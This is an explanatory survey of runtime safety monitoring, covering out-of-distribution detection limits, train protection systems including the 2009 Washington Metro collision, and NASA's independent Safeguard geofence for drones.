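A generative model learns how likely each possible image is, given the training data, so a system could use one to refuse images with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this check can fail. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model assigned a much higher likelihood to the house numbers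 than to new images of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model produced the same result. The effect did not occur when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

A biased coin helps explain this. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it because real sequences have about 600 heads. In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) argued that images behave similarly, so a detector should check whether an image's likelihood is typical instead of whether it is high. This test caught several of the cases that had fooled the earlier method. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the images most prone to wrongly receiving high likelihoods are simpler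 than the training data. This is a concern for a landing system because fog makes images simpler.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined whether any method could work in general in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a proof they first published in 2022. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as the amount of familiar data grows, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be. They proved that this is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, and in some cases even if they cannot. The difficulty is that the training data contain no unfamiliar examples, so the same training set is compatible with many kinds of unfamiliar input, and a rule that suits one kind may fail on another. Detection is learnable under narrower conditions, such as when the unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and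 style. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results turn positive under a weaker definition of learnability, which roughly lets the amount of data needed vary from problem to problem. The correction is fair, but it doesn't much help an engineer who has to say in advance how much data is enough.

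Performance improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues found that even the largest model they tested, trained on images from across the internet, left over 5% error on a difficult test that no feature-based score could remove. Training a network with an extra class for "anything else" worked only when the examples in that class resembled the unfamiliar images that came later. Training a network to give less confident outputs on unusual images improved detection on most tests, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects under altered conditions, such as noise. This would be a poor tradeoff for a landing system, because a network that works in slight haze is more useful than one that only detects it.

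Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) present the hardest recent test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They searched ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, for mislabelled pictures that belong to none of those classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. With the false-alarm rate at 5%, every combination of model and detector missed at least 51% of the 655 images. On 11 older test sets, the best detector for one strong model missed between 1.2% and 48.2%.

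The best detectors in this test compared each image with the names of the known classes and with a long list of similar things that a language model had suggested. When the researchers replaced that list with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the best miss rate fell to 6%, so the model could tell the objects apart when given the right names. Engineers can supply names for fog, rain and glare, but not for conditions that nobody has thought of.

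### Why statistical guarantees lapse outside the bounds

Some monitors use a method with a mathematical guarantee, such as conformal prediction. In one version, engineers collect 999 familiar frames, compute an unfamiliarity score for each and set the threshold at the 950th lowest score. If the next frame comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time, however poor the network is.

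The proof depends entirely on the "equally likely" assumption, which holds if the new frame resembles the calibration frames but fails outside the system's bounds. When the system first encounters fog, the scores might all be high, in which case the monitor works, or all be low, in which case it misses the fog. The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar frames but does not ensure that the monitor will detect unfamiliar ones.

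*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that continually adjusting the threshold to recent data cannot fully work unless somebody labels the data. Suppose 10% of new frames are unfamiliar and score just like the most unusual 5% of familiar frames. The share of frames above the old threshold then rises from 5% to 14.5%. Harmless drift, such as a change of season, could produce exactly the same scores with no unfamiliar frames. To keep false alarms at 5% under drift, the monitor can flag only the top 5% of frames, or about a third of those above the old threshold. Because it cannot tell the two cases apart, it must do the same when the frames really are unfamiliar, so it catches only about a third of them. The old threshold would have caught them all.

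### The false-alarm problem

Most alarms about a rare event are false, as with warnings of poor visibility on the road. Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar frames with a false-alarm rate of 5%. That would be far better than any result in Rozumnyi and colleagues' test, but in 100,000 frames the monitor would still raise 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so just under 2% of its alarms would be real.

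An operator who finds that 49 alarms in 50 are false will want to loosen the threshold. The monitor will then miss more unfamiliar frames, and how many more depends on how far the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames overlap. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% lowers detection from 95% to 58%. In 100,000 frames, the monitor now raises 58 real alarms and 100 false ones. The alarms are now believable enough to act on, but the monitor misses 42 unfamiliar frames instead of 5.

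Waiting for several alarms in a row is unlikely to solve the problem of false alarms, because successive frames of one approach are nearly identical. If frames were independent, three successive false alarms would occur about one time in 8,000, but whatever caused the first will probably cause the next two. Dario and colleagues had to keep all the images of a runway together when they split their data for training and validation, because the images were too similar to count as separate evidence.

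### Restricting the permitted domain at run time

How disruptive an alarm is also depends on how the system responds. If every alarm ends the landing, operators will tolerate very few alarms. In *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) proposed a milder response for cars, in which the system shrinks its permitted domain to what it can still handle, called a restricted operational domain.

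*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a process in which health monitors report the state of the car's components. A manager program translates the reports into restrictions on the original operational design domain (ODD), and a further monitor checks whether the car is still within the restricted ODD. If it is not, a supervisor selects a response, such as an emergency manoeuvre. This is more flexible than the simplex architecture, which switches between a main and a backup controller. In Nolte and colleagues' example, a car that cannot see behind it should not change lanes, but it can still drive straight across a junction because it sees every road ahead. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, reports a working implementation.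 Nolte and colleagues note, however, that the 2018 design did not specify how the restrictions would feed into the car's ordinary driving decisions.

The restriction can also be a matter of degree. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, calculate a speed limit for rain from the range of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The limit is the speed *v* at which the car's stopping distance equals the distance *D* at which the lidar can still detect an object:

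(*v* + *ρa*)² / (2*μg*) + *vρ* + ½*ρ*²*a* = *D*.

Here *ρ* is the response time, *a* the car's maximum possible acceleration during that time, *μ* the friction of the road and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², a friction of 0.6 and a lidar range of 100 metres, the limit is about 110 km/h. If rain cuts the friction to 0.5 and the range to 50 metres, the limit falls to about 68 km/h. The figures are illustrative, but they show that the method has the advantage of letting the car slow down and carry on.

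Similarly, if a landing system's camera were slightly out of focus, the system could shorten the 3-nautical-mile limit to a distance at which the runway looks large enough for the blur not to matter.

But the system must first detect the fault. For rain, this doesn't require a learned model, since a gauge can measure the rainfall and engineers can test beforehand how much range the lidar loses. An unfocused lens has to be detected from the images. Dario and colleagues' image monitor rejected every image with medium or strong defocus blur. With light blur, it caught 30% of the network's errors and rejected 35% of its correct results.

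## Train protection and the 2009 Washington Metro collision

Railways avoid much of this difficulty because a train does not have to determine from its own sensors whether the track ahead is clear. Equipment beside the track detects which sections other trains occupy. A control system then gives each train a movement authority, permission to travel as far as a stated point, and an onboard computer applies the brakes if the train is about to pass that point. Trains need this help more than most vehicles because they cannot steer around an obstacle and, at speed, usually cannot stop within the distance the driver can see.

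### From the track to the brakes

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a common standard meant to replace Europe's many national systems. According to Siemens Mobility's *European Train Control System*, the form that dominates today is Level 2, which does without signals beside the line. It works in four steps:

1. Trackside equipment detects the trains on each section of track. As the IET's *ETCS Modern Rail Transportation Safety* notes, this equipment lies outside the ETCS standard itself.
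2. The interlocking, which controls the points and signals, sets a route for the train and blocks any route that would conflict with it.
3. A radio block centre combines the interlocking's data with position reports from the trains and sends each train its movement authority by radio.
4. The computer on board compares the train's position and speed with the authority and commands the brakes if necessary.

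The train partly measures its own position. The European Commission's *Subsystems and Constituents of the ERTMS* (ERTMS is the wider signalling standard that includes ETCS) describes balises, small devices fixed to the track that are powered by a passing train's antenna. They give the train position references and data such as speed limits and gradients. Between balises, the train uses an odometer, typically a wheel sensor combined with radar, to estimate its speed and the distance it has travelled.

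Of the four jobs, only setting the bound is wholly external. The train does part of the measuring and all of the braking, though neither depends on the driver's judgement.

### The braking curve

The computer on board has to decide when to intervene. This is the problem of the car and the wall again, with much longer distances. A train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs

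40² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,140 metres

to stop. If the brakes take two seconds to act, the train covers another 80 metres first, so the computer must command them about 1,220 metres before the end of the authority. Repeating the calculation for lower speeds gives a braking curve. With 500 metres left the train may travel at no more than 25 m/s (90 km/h), and with 100 metres left at about 10.5 m/s (38 km/h).

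Small errors add a lot to the stopping distance. If the odometer reads 2% low, the train is really travelling at 40.8 m/s and needs almost 50 metres more to stop. A 1% downhill slope cuts the deceleration to about 0.6 m/s² and adds about 190 metres. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) therefore has the computer make worst-case assumptions about its speed measurement and about how the train moves before the brakes take full effect. The formula must also use a deceleration that the train is guaranteed to achieve, rather than its nominal one. On dry rails, engineers can estimate this statistically from the variation between brake components. Braking on wet rails is still very hard to model, so they rely on field tests.

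ETCS warns the driver before it takes over. It first indicates that braking should begin, then displays a falling permitted speed, and sounds a warning if the driver exceeds it. If the driver still does nothing, ETCS applies the brakes. Tesla's camera alert has a similar purpose, but the car does not intervene in a comparable way when the driver misses it. The European Railway Agency dismisses older railway systems that react only after a train has passed a red signal, comparing them to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

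The standard allows the onboard equipment to fail to command necessary braking no more than about once in a billion hours. This target covers only how the equipment responds to the information it receives. If the movement authority is wrong, equipment that meets the target will enforce the wrong limit.

### Chatsworth and the US mandate

The American counterpart is Positive Train Control (PTC). In the version that most freight railroads use, a central office radios the train its authority and any temporary speed limits, and trackside equipment broadcasts the state of signals and switches. A computer in the locomotive finds the train's position with GPS and a stored track map, calculates a braking curve, and stops the train if the engineer (the driver) does not.

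The United States made PTC compulsory because of a collision at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, on 12 September 2008. The engineer of a Metrolink commuter train was sending text messages and missed a red signal. According to Trains' *A decade after Chatsworth wreck, risk of ‘tragic’ accidents remains*, the train ran through a switch set against it and entered a curve at about 43 mph. Twenty-one seconds later it hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people, including the engineer, and sent 102 to hospital. The railway had set and displayed the correct limit but relied on the engineer alone to obey it. The NTSB found that PTC would have stopped the train short of the signal.

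In the Los Angeles Times' *Off track on safer trains* (2013), NTSB member Robert Sumwalt wrote that the board had been asking since 1970 for a system to prevent train collisions. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Status Report* (2015) describes a GPS-based system that the railroad BNSF helped develop in the 1980s and later abandoned. Congress passed a law requiring PTC a month after the Chatsworth collision, but the railroads took twelve years to comply. By 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it.

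It is hard to say how many accidents PTC has prevented since then, because a train that brakes before a red signal leaves no accident to investigate, and collisions like Chatsworth were already rare. The best evidence comes from accidents on lines without PTC, where the NTSB could trace the sequence of events and identify when the system would have intervened. Chatsworth is a strong example because the signal was working and the train was under power. Such cases show that PTC can prevent a particular type of accident, but not how often it does.

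The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* lists four types of incident that PTC is designed to prevent: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position. The list does not include collisions with cars stalled on level crossings. The PTC mandate covers 41 railroads, according to the AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*: the seven largest freight companies, Amtrak, 28 commuter railroads, and five smaller freight railroads that host passenger trains. The mandate does not cover city metros.

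### The collision at Fort Totten

Washington's metro already had the kind of protection that was missing at Chatsworth. Its automatic train control, designed in the early 1970s, detected trains through the rails, sent each one a speed limit and braked any that exceeded it. It could also drive the trains while an operator in the cab supervised.

Shortly before 5 p.m. on 22 June 2009, train 214 stopped on a curve north of Fort Totten station. Train 112, running under automatic control, stopped some way behind it, and its operator announced that there was a train ahead. About 17 seconds later the control system sent train 112 a speed command of 55 mph. The train accelerated and hit train 214 at about 49 mph. The collision killed nine people on train 112, including the operator, and sent 52 people to hospital.

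The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced the cause to a track circuit, which detects trains on one block of track. A transmitter at one end of the block sends a coded electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. As long as the signal arrives, it keeps a relay energized, and the control system treats the block as vacant. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal from the receiver, so the relay de-energizes and the system treats the block as occupied.

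Engineers call this design fail-safe because a cut cable or a dead transmitter also interrupts the signal, so the block counts as occupied and trains stop unnecessarily but safely. The design protects against the loss of a signal, but the fault at Fort Totten produced a false one. An amplifier in the transmitter was giving off stray pulses, known as parasitic oscillation, which travelled to the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of through the rails. The pulses were close enough to the real signal to keep the relay energized while a train stood on the block.

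On 17 June, a crew replaced the part that feeds the signal into the rails and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. From then on, the circuit missed almost every train that crossed it. The NTSB did not blame the new part, because the higher power was within the equipment's design limits and circuits made entirely of original parts had the same oscillation.

The fault caused no collision for five days because trains coasted out of the faulty block before they stopped. The system sends speed commands only to blocks that register as occupied, and a train that receives no command defaults to a speed limit of zero and brakes. Trains therefore began to slow in the faulty block, but they reached the next one, were detected there and carried on. Train 214 entered more slowly, at about 25 mph, because its operator was driving manually behind another train, and it stopped entirely within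 the 738-foot block. Railways use stopping as the standard fallback, but it protects a train only if the system can still detect it.

The speed commands looked normal to both operators. The operator of train 214 assumed that his zero speed command was due to the train in front of him, as it often was. The operator of train 112 received the command she would have expected once the line ahead had cleared. The curve and a fence kept her from getting a full view of train 214 until she was 470 feet away. She applied the emergency brake, but the NTSB calculated that even if she had reacted instantly at 470 feet, her train would have hit train 214 at 24 mph.

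A forward-looking sensor on train 112 might have done better. The rear of train 214 was partly visible from 1,180 feet, and the NTSB's figures imply that train 112 could have stopped in roughly 600. Recognising a stationary train from a partial view around a bend is difficult for a sensor and prone to false alarms, but the sensor's errors would have been independent of a faulty amplifier in an equipment room.

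### The missed warnings

Similar collisions nearly happened twice in June 2005, when a track circuit in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn failed to detect first one stopped train and then another. Each time, the operator of the following train saw the train ahead and braked by hand, stopping about 50 feet short the first time and about 20 feet short the second. Engineers suspected a short circuit between two cables but could not confirm it, and they replaced the whole track circuit. One engineer kept the old modules, and when investigators tested them in 2009, they found the same kind of oscillation as at Fort Totten. Records showed that the track circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988, the earliest year with data.

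The engineers came up with two good precautions without knowing the cause. First, a 2005 bulletin told technicians to test the middle of each track circuit as well as its ends. Technicians test a circuit by laying a conductor, or shunt, across the rails to imitate an axle, and the engineers had discovered that a circuit could pass at its ends while failing to detect anything in the middle. The second precaution was a program that searched the records for impossible movements. If a block becomes vacant less than three seconds after the next block becomes occupied, the circuit has probably stopped detecting the train, because even a short train cannot clear a block that fast.

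The improved test and the program would probably both have exposed the fault at Fort Totten, but neither had become routine. None of the technicians interviewed after the accident was familiar with the test. Managers said that staff ran the program monthly or even weekly, but the transit authority could find no records of those runs.

The leader of the crew that worked on the Fort Totten circuit said she had tested it at three points and watched two trains pass without noticing a problem. The data show that the circuit failed to detect the first train. Other technicians then tested it only at the transmitter end, the only place where investigators later found that it still worked reliably. Both crews saw the circuit flicker between vacant and occupied with no train present. The maintenance desk opened a work order for this on the morning of 17 June, but nobody acted on it before the collision.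 A supervisor told investigators he would have shut down a circuit in that state, but that "the mentality now is move trains."

The control centre's computers had also detected signs of the fault. They raised an alarm whenever a block's status did not fit the movement of trains around it, which happened about 8,000 times a week across the network. Most of these alarms came from about 100 troublesome circuits. The transit authority had classed the alarms as minor, so they cleared themselves after a minute if nobody responded. The software also deleted any train that had been missing from the track data for 30 seconds, because flickering circuits created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week. It deleted train 214 about half a minute before the collision.

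The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to realise what was about to happen. This seems right, because their screens took data from the same track circuits as the automatic protection, and one fault caused errors in both. This was a common-cause failure, like the icing of the probes on flight 447, except that here all the faulty equipment was on the ground.

### The recommendations

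Three weeks after the accident, the NTSB urged the transit authority to analyse its track data in real time and generate an automatic alert whenever a train disappeared from the data. It said the alert should prompt action, such as stopping trains immediately or restricting their speed. The authority already had the data to do this. The protection system set speeds using only the current state of each block, so it could accept that a train had entered a block and then disappeared. A system that also used data from the previous few seconds could have rejected this. The remedy would still depend on the track circuits, but data from neighbouring circuits could contradict a faulty one.

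In its final report in July 2010, the NTSB recommended removing every circuit module of the type that had failed. By then technicians had tested 1,482 circuits and found 82 with the same kind of oscillation, eight of them with pulses strong enough to need correction. The NTSB also called for a safety analysis covering every foreseeable way the system could fail to detect a train. A 1980 analysis had considered how trains might collide but had not examined failures inside the track circuits.

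The NTSB also criticised the transit authority for lacking a safety culture, the manufacturer for not providing a maintenance plan that would have revealed the stray signals, and the regional oversight committee for having too little power. The Federal Transit Administration, which funds metros, could not set safety rules for them either. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to keep seeking that authority, which Congress granted in 2012.

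After the accident, the transit authority had operators drive all trains manually, with the automatic system still limiting their speed. Manual driving may have made the operators more attentive, but it did not fix the fault. The NTSB pointed out that the circuit would have failed to detect train 214 in either mode.

### What makes railways easier to control from outside

External enforcement suits railways unusually well, despite its failures at Fort Totten. A train moves along a line, so one number can specify how far it may go. Its route is fixed, so engineers can survey every gradient and speed limit in advance. Most importantly, one authority controls all the traffic. No train may enter a section without permission, and every train is built so that its wheels complete the circuit that detects it.

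Few other systems have all these advantages. A drone can move in three dimensions, has no rails through which it can be detected, and may not be able to stop safely where it is. A robotaxi company can command its whole fleet at once, but not other drivers or pedestrians, and it may learn of dangerous water on a road only from a weather alert, which can arrive too late. A railway loses its advantage at a level crossing, where it shares the ground with traffic it does not control. Software is in some ways closer to a railway than a road is, because whoever runs the computer can decide which connections exist. However, a program can do far more than move forwards or stop, so its limits are harder to write down.

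Even railways are moving some of the measuring back on board trains. Two newer ETCS modes allow trains to run closer together than fixed blocks permit. According to Siemens Mobility, both depend on equipment that continuously checks that a train's vehicles are all still coupled and reports the train's length to the radio block centre. This would make the railway less dependent on track circuits. But if some wagons came loose and the equipment failed to detect it, the radio block centre could treat the track they stood on as clear.

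## NASA's independent geofence for drones

A drone has no rails that ground equipment could use to detect it, so the equipment that enforces its boundary usually has to fly with it. Commercial drones typically enforce the boundary with a geofence built into the autopilot's software.

*UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, describes the weakness of a geofence that shares the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system. If the processor freezes, the drone loses both its steering and its geofence. If the position estimate is 50 metres out, the autopilot flies 50 metres off course, and the geofence doesn't detect the error because it uses the same estimate. Most commercial autopilots do not meet aviation safety standards, and the researchers say the reliability of existing geofences is unknown. Their best-known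 example of a runaway drone is an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy unmanned helicopter that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and flew into protected airspace around Washington.

### How Safeguard works

NASA's Langley Research Center built a device called Safeguard to remove this dependence. It uses a simplex design, with the drone's ordinary autopilot as the main controller. Dill, Young and Hayhurst, in *SAFEGUARD* (2016), start from the premise that losing a drone is not in itself a catastrophe, since nobody is on board. Unlike Auto GCAS, which has to save the aircraft, Safeguard can let a drone crash as long as it hurts no one. If the device can guarantee that crashes will be harmless to people, the rest of the drone can be built from cheap parts.

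Safeguard has its own battery, processor, satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. It takes no data from the drone during flight, and optical isolators on its outputs keep electrical signals from entering through them. Before take-off, the operator loads one area that the drone must stay inside and any number of areas it must stay out of, each a polygon with a floor and a ceiling. The operator also loads a few figures that affect how the drone moves through the air, such as its mass and drag. Both of Safeguard's output lines signal "violation" at start-up and change to "compliant" only once the device confirms that the drone is within its limits, so the drone cannot take off without Safeguard's clearance.

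In flight, Safeguard must repeatedly determine whether a point lies inside a polygon. One of its two methods, ray casting, draws a straight line from the point to infinity and counts how many times the line crosses the polygon's edges. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. For example, if the permitted area is U-shaped and a drone is hovering between the two arms, a line from the drone through one arm crosses two edges, so the drone is outside. The other method counts how many times the boundary winds around the point.

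These rules are simple, but awkward cases such as a line that passes exactly through a corner can produce wrong answers. The researchers therefore specified the main functions mathematically and proved many of their components correct with PVS, a program that checks proofs. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove the whole ray-casting method, and that the proofs assume numbers of unlimited precision, whereas a computer rounds. They therefore also ran the code on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Wherever the code and the specification disagreed about a point, they checked that it lay very close to an edge. Rounding errors there matter much less than an error of several metres in the drone's position.

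The device also predicts how far the drone could travel if it lost power at that moment. It draws a cut-off line at that distance inside the true boundary and a warning line further in. When the drone reaches the warning line, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can brake or turn away. If the drone still reaches the cut-off line, Safeguard treats this as a loss of control by the autopilot and ends the flight through a second output that bypasses it. On an electric drone, this output can trigger a cutter that severs a battery cable, and on a petrol one it can choke the fuel line. A winged aircraft could glide too far without power, so the mechanism may also have to force its control surfaces into positions that bring it down quickly.

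### How large the buffer must be

A simplified calculation shows how much space the cut-off needs. Ignoring drag, an object takes √(2*h*/*g*) seconds to fall from height *h*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 120 metres, just under the 400-foot limit for small drones in the United States, that is

√(2 × 120 / 9.81) ≈ 4.9 seconds.

A drone flying at 15 m/s keeps its forward speed as it falls and lands about 74 metres further on. If the cut-off takes half a second to work, the drone covers another 7.5 metres first. If its measured position may be wrong by 5 metres, the cut-off line must move in another 5 metres. The cut-off must therefore come about 87 metres inside the true boundary.

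| Speed | Height | Distance covered while falling | Delay and position error | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 120 m | 74 m | 12.5 m | 87 m |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 37 m | 12.5 m | 50 m |
| 8 m/s | 30 m | 20 m | 9 m | 29 m |

In a field 200 metres wide, a margin of 87 metres on each side leaves a strip 26 metres wide in which the drone may fly at that speed and height. At 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres, the strip is 142 metres wide.

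A drone that still obeys its controls needs less room. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, give the distance at which a warning must come if the drone is to brake to a halt before the boundary:

*d* = *c*Δ + 2*σ* + *c*²/(2*a*).

Here *c* is the speed towards the boundary, Δ the time between position updates, *σ* the standard deviation of the position error and *a* the deceleration. With *c* = 15 m/s, Δ = 0.5 seconds, 2*σ* = 5 metres and *a* = 5 m/s², the distance is 35 metres, about 40% of the 87 metres needed for a fall.

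Safeguard's warning has to come earlier than that, because it must precede the cut-off. It can come only slightly before the cut-off, though, because Safeguard recalculates the buffer as the speed changes. In the example, each second of braking moves the cut-off line about 27 metres closer to the boundary, while the drone advances less than 15 metres, so a drone that starts braking before it reaches the line will not catch up with it. A warning distance 20% greater than the cut-off distance would give the autopilot 17 metres, or just over a second, to react.

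Wind is harder to allow for. A drone hovering in a 10 m/s wind has no ground speed, so the simple formula gives a fall distance of zero, but the wind could carry it tens of metres sideways once its motors stop. NASA's researchers listed wind as unfinished work. They were considering worst-case assumptions based on forecasts and a ban on take-off above a certain wind speed.

### Flight tests

The researchers flew the first prototype on several rotorcraft with different autopilots and wired the cut-off to disconnect the motors. Some flights ended in avoidance manoeuvres and others in termination. *SAFEGUARD* (Young, Dill and colleagues, 2017) reports more detailed tests of a later prototype on an eight-rotor drone at Langley.

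In the first of two scenarios, the researchers left Safeguard's outputs unconnected and flew the drone back and forth across the boundary of a simple rectangle. They compared Safeguard's recorded signals with the flight path and found no false alarms or missed detections. This is a good way to test detection separately from response, but they do not say how many crossings they made, so it is hard to tell how rare errors would have to be for the test to miss them.

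In the second scenario, the drone followed a road for about 200 metres at 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres. Its flight plan deliberately led into a forbidden zone above a junction. When everything worked, the warning made the autopilot stop and back away. The drone approached the zone twice more, each time more slowly because it had less room to accelerate, so the warnings came closer to the zone. The researchers then simulated a failed autopilot that did not respond to the warning and flew on. Safeguard's second output ended the flight before the drone reached the zone.

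In the test, this output triggered a forced landing instead of cutting the power, to avoid damaging the drone. The test showed that Safeguard could detect the failure and act in time. It did not test the prediction of where a drone would fall, which is used to set the size of the buffer.

NASA later made Safeguard one of several monitors in a larger system. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes 61 flights in which the system only recorded the commands it would have given, followed by 54 in which it could send them to the autopilot. Other monitors tracked the battery, the radio link, satellite reception and the distance to buildings. Once a second, the software also estimated where the drone would hit the ground if it went out of control, and combined this with the number of people there,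 whether they were indoors, and the energy of the impact. Depending on the danger, the system could order the drone to hover, fly to an assigned landing point or land at once. If several monitors raised alarms at the same time, the system chose the most urgent response.

On one flight, the system made the drone hover twice because it had come within 50 feet of a building. Later, as the drone approached a dense crowd while close to a building, the system correctly directed it to the assigned landing point instead of making it hover. Above an even denser crowd, the system commanded an immediate landing, and the pilot took over after the descent had begun. In a real city, that command could have landed the drone among the people the system was meant to protect, although a controlled landing is much less dangerous than a fall.

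The crowds, the buildings and a constant 8 m/s wind existed only in the software. The researchers used the wind to keep the estimated chance of losing control high enough to trigger responses. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can verify that the system follows its rules but cannot fully validate it for real conditions. The system was also less independent than the original Safeguard, because every command, including Safeguard's own order to land, went through the ordinary autopilot. Ancel and colleagues note that a full version would need a separate, highly assured controller in case the autopilot stopped responding.

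### What an independent fence cannot do

Safeguard enforces its stored polygons even if they are wrong. If a surveyor omits a school from the forbidden areas, the device will let the drone fly over the school, just as a train's onboard computer will enforce a mistaken movement authority. NASA's researchers propose to hold boundary data to the standards for airliners' navigation databases, which cover accuracy, completeness and protection against corruption. Keeping the data current may be harder. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* reports that on 20 December 2024, after a wave of drone sightings, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced temporary restrictions over 51 utility sites in New Jersey and New York. A polygon file loaded the day before would not have included these restrictions.

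Safeguard's other weak point is its position data. Its satellite receiver is separate from the drone's, but both use the same satellites, so a jammer or a row of tall buildings can affect both at once, which is another case of the common-cause problem. For their tests, the researchers added Locata, a positioning system that uses small transmitters on the ground. It doesn't depend on satellites, but it works only where somebody has installed the transmitters. In 2016 the researchers knew of no independent system with worldwide coverage that was reliable enough.

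The original device also has no information about people. It assumes that a crash is acceptable anywhere in the permitted area, such as an uninhabited field. Without drag, a drone falling from 120 metres would hit the ground at nearly 50 m/s, or about 175 km/h. For flights near people, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues suggest stopping the motors and opening a parachute, but a drone under a parachute drifts with the wind and would need a different buffer.

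A false alarm is therefore much worse with a drone than on a railway, where it stops a train. The safest response is also unclear if Safeguard loses its position data in mid-flight. Cutting the power could bring down a drone that was well inside its area, while letting it fly on would leave it with no geofence.

Balachandran and colleagues propose a gentler method, a filter that scales down any command that would take the drone across the boundary and lets other commands through. In their simulations, a pilot inspecting a structure repeatedly strayed into the forbidden zone without the filter but never did with it. The filter would suit cases where the pilot is careless but the drone is working properly. It works through the drone's own controls, though, so it could not have stopped the Fire Scout.

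The two methods can work in sequence. According to iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, a European standard for "geocaging", or keeping a drone inside an area, requires the drone to return automatically if it leaves its planned area and to end the flight if it crosses a wider outer limit. Safeguard is stricter because it ends the flight early enough for the wreckage to land inside the limit.

### DJI's move from no-fly zones to warnings

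Consumer drones have instead used built-in geofences. On 26 January 2015, a drone made by the Chinese company DJI crashed in the White House grounds. Kedmey (2015) reported that DJI would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and add no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports. DJI set these bounds, and the drone itself enforced them. According to Fortune (2015), it compared its own GPS position with a map and would not enter restricted airspace.

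On 13 January 2025 DJI ended these refusals in the United States. According to DJI (2025), the former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts pilots but leaves the decision to them. The app now displays the FAA's official map data. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries, including France and Germany, in January 2024.

The company gave its reasons in a second post, *DJI's GEO System Is An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool*. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and none had made geofencing compulsory in the decade since DJI introduced it. They had instead chosen measures such as Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone. The old geofence also blocked legitimate flights. A pilot could get instant approval from the FAA's automated system and still have to wait for DJI's staff to unlock the drone, which was a particular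 problem for rescue services. DJI's zones around airports did not always match the FAA's, so pilots could not rely on them to know where they were allowed to fly.

These are good arguments against that particular fence, though better maps and faster unlocking would have addressed the last two. DJI's claim that the system was never an enforcement tool is harder to accept, because the system kept drones out of the zones. The company also said there was "no evidence of increased risk" after the European change, but gave no figures.

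The FAA confirmed that the law does not require geofencing, according to cUAS Hub. The most prominent critic, DJI's former head of policy Brendan Schulman, called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy". Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that he was especially worried about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Blocking a flight works even if these pilots don't read a warning that could have helped them.

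Engadget adds that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones under 250 grams, which removes the main substitute for the fence. The week before the change, a DJI drone of that class damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. The accident shows how dangerous such a flight can be, but it is weak evidence for keeping the old fence, which was still in force at the time. A device like Safeguard is not a realistic alternative for these drones either, because its target weight of 8 ounces (about 227 grams) would nearly double the weight of the drone.

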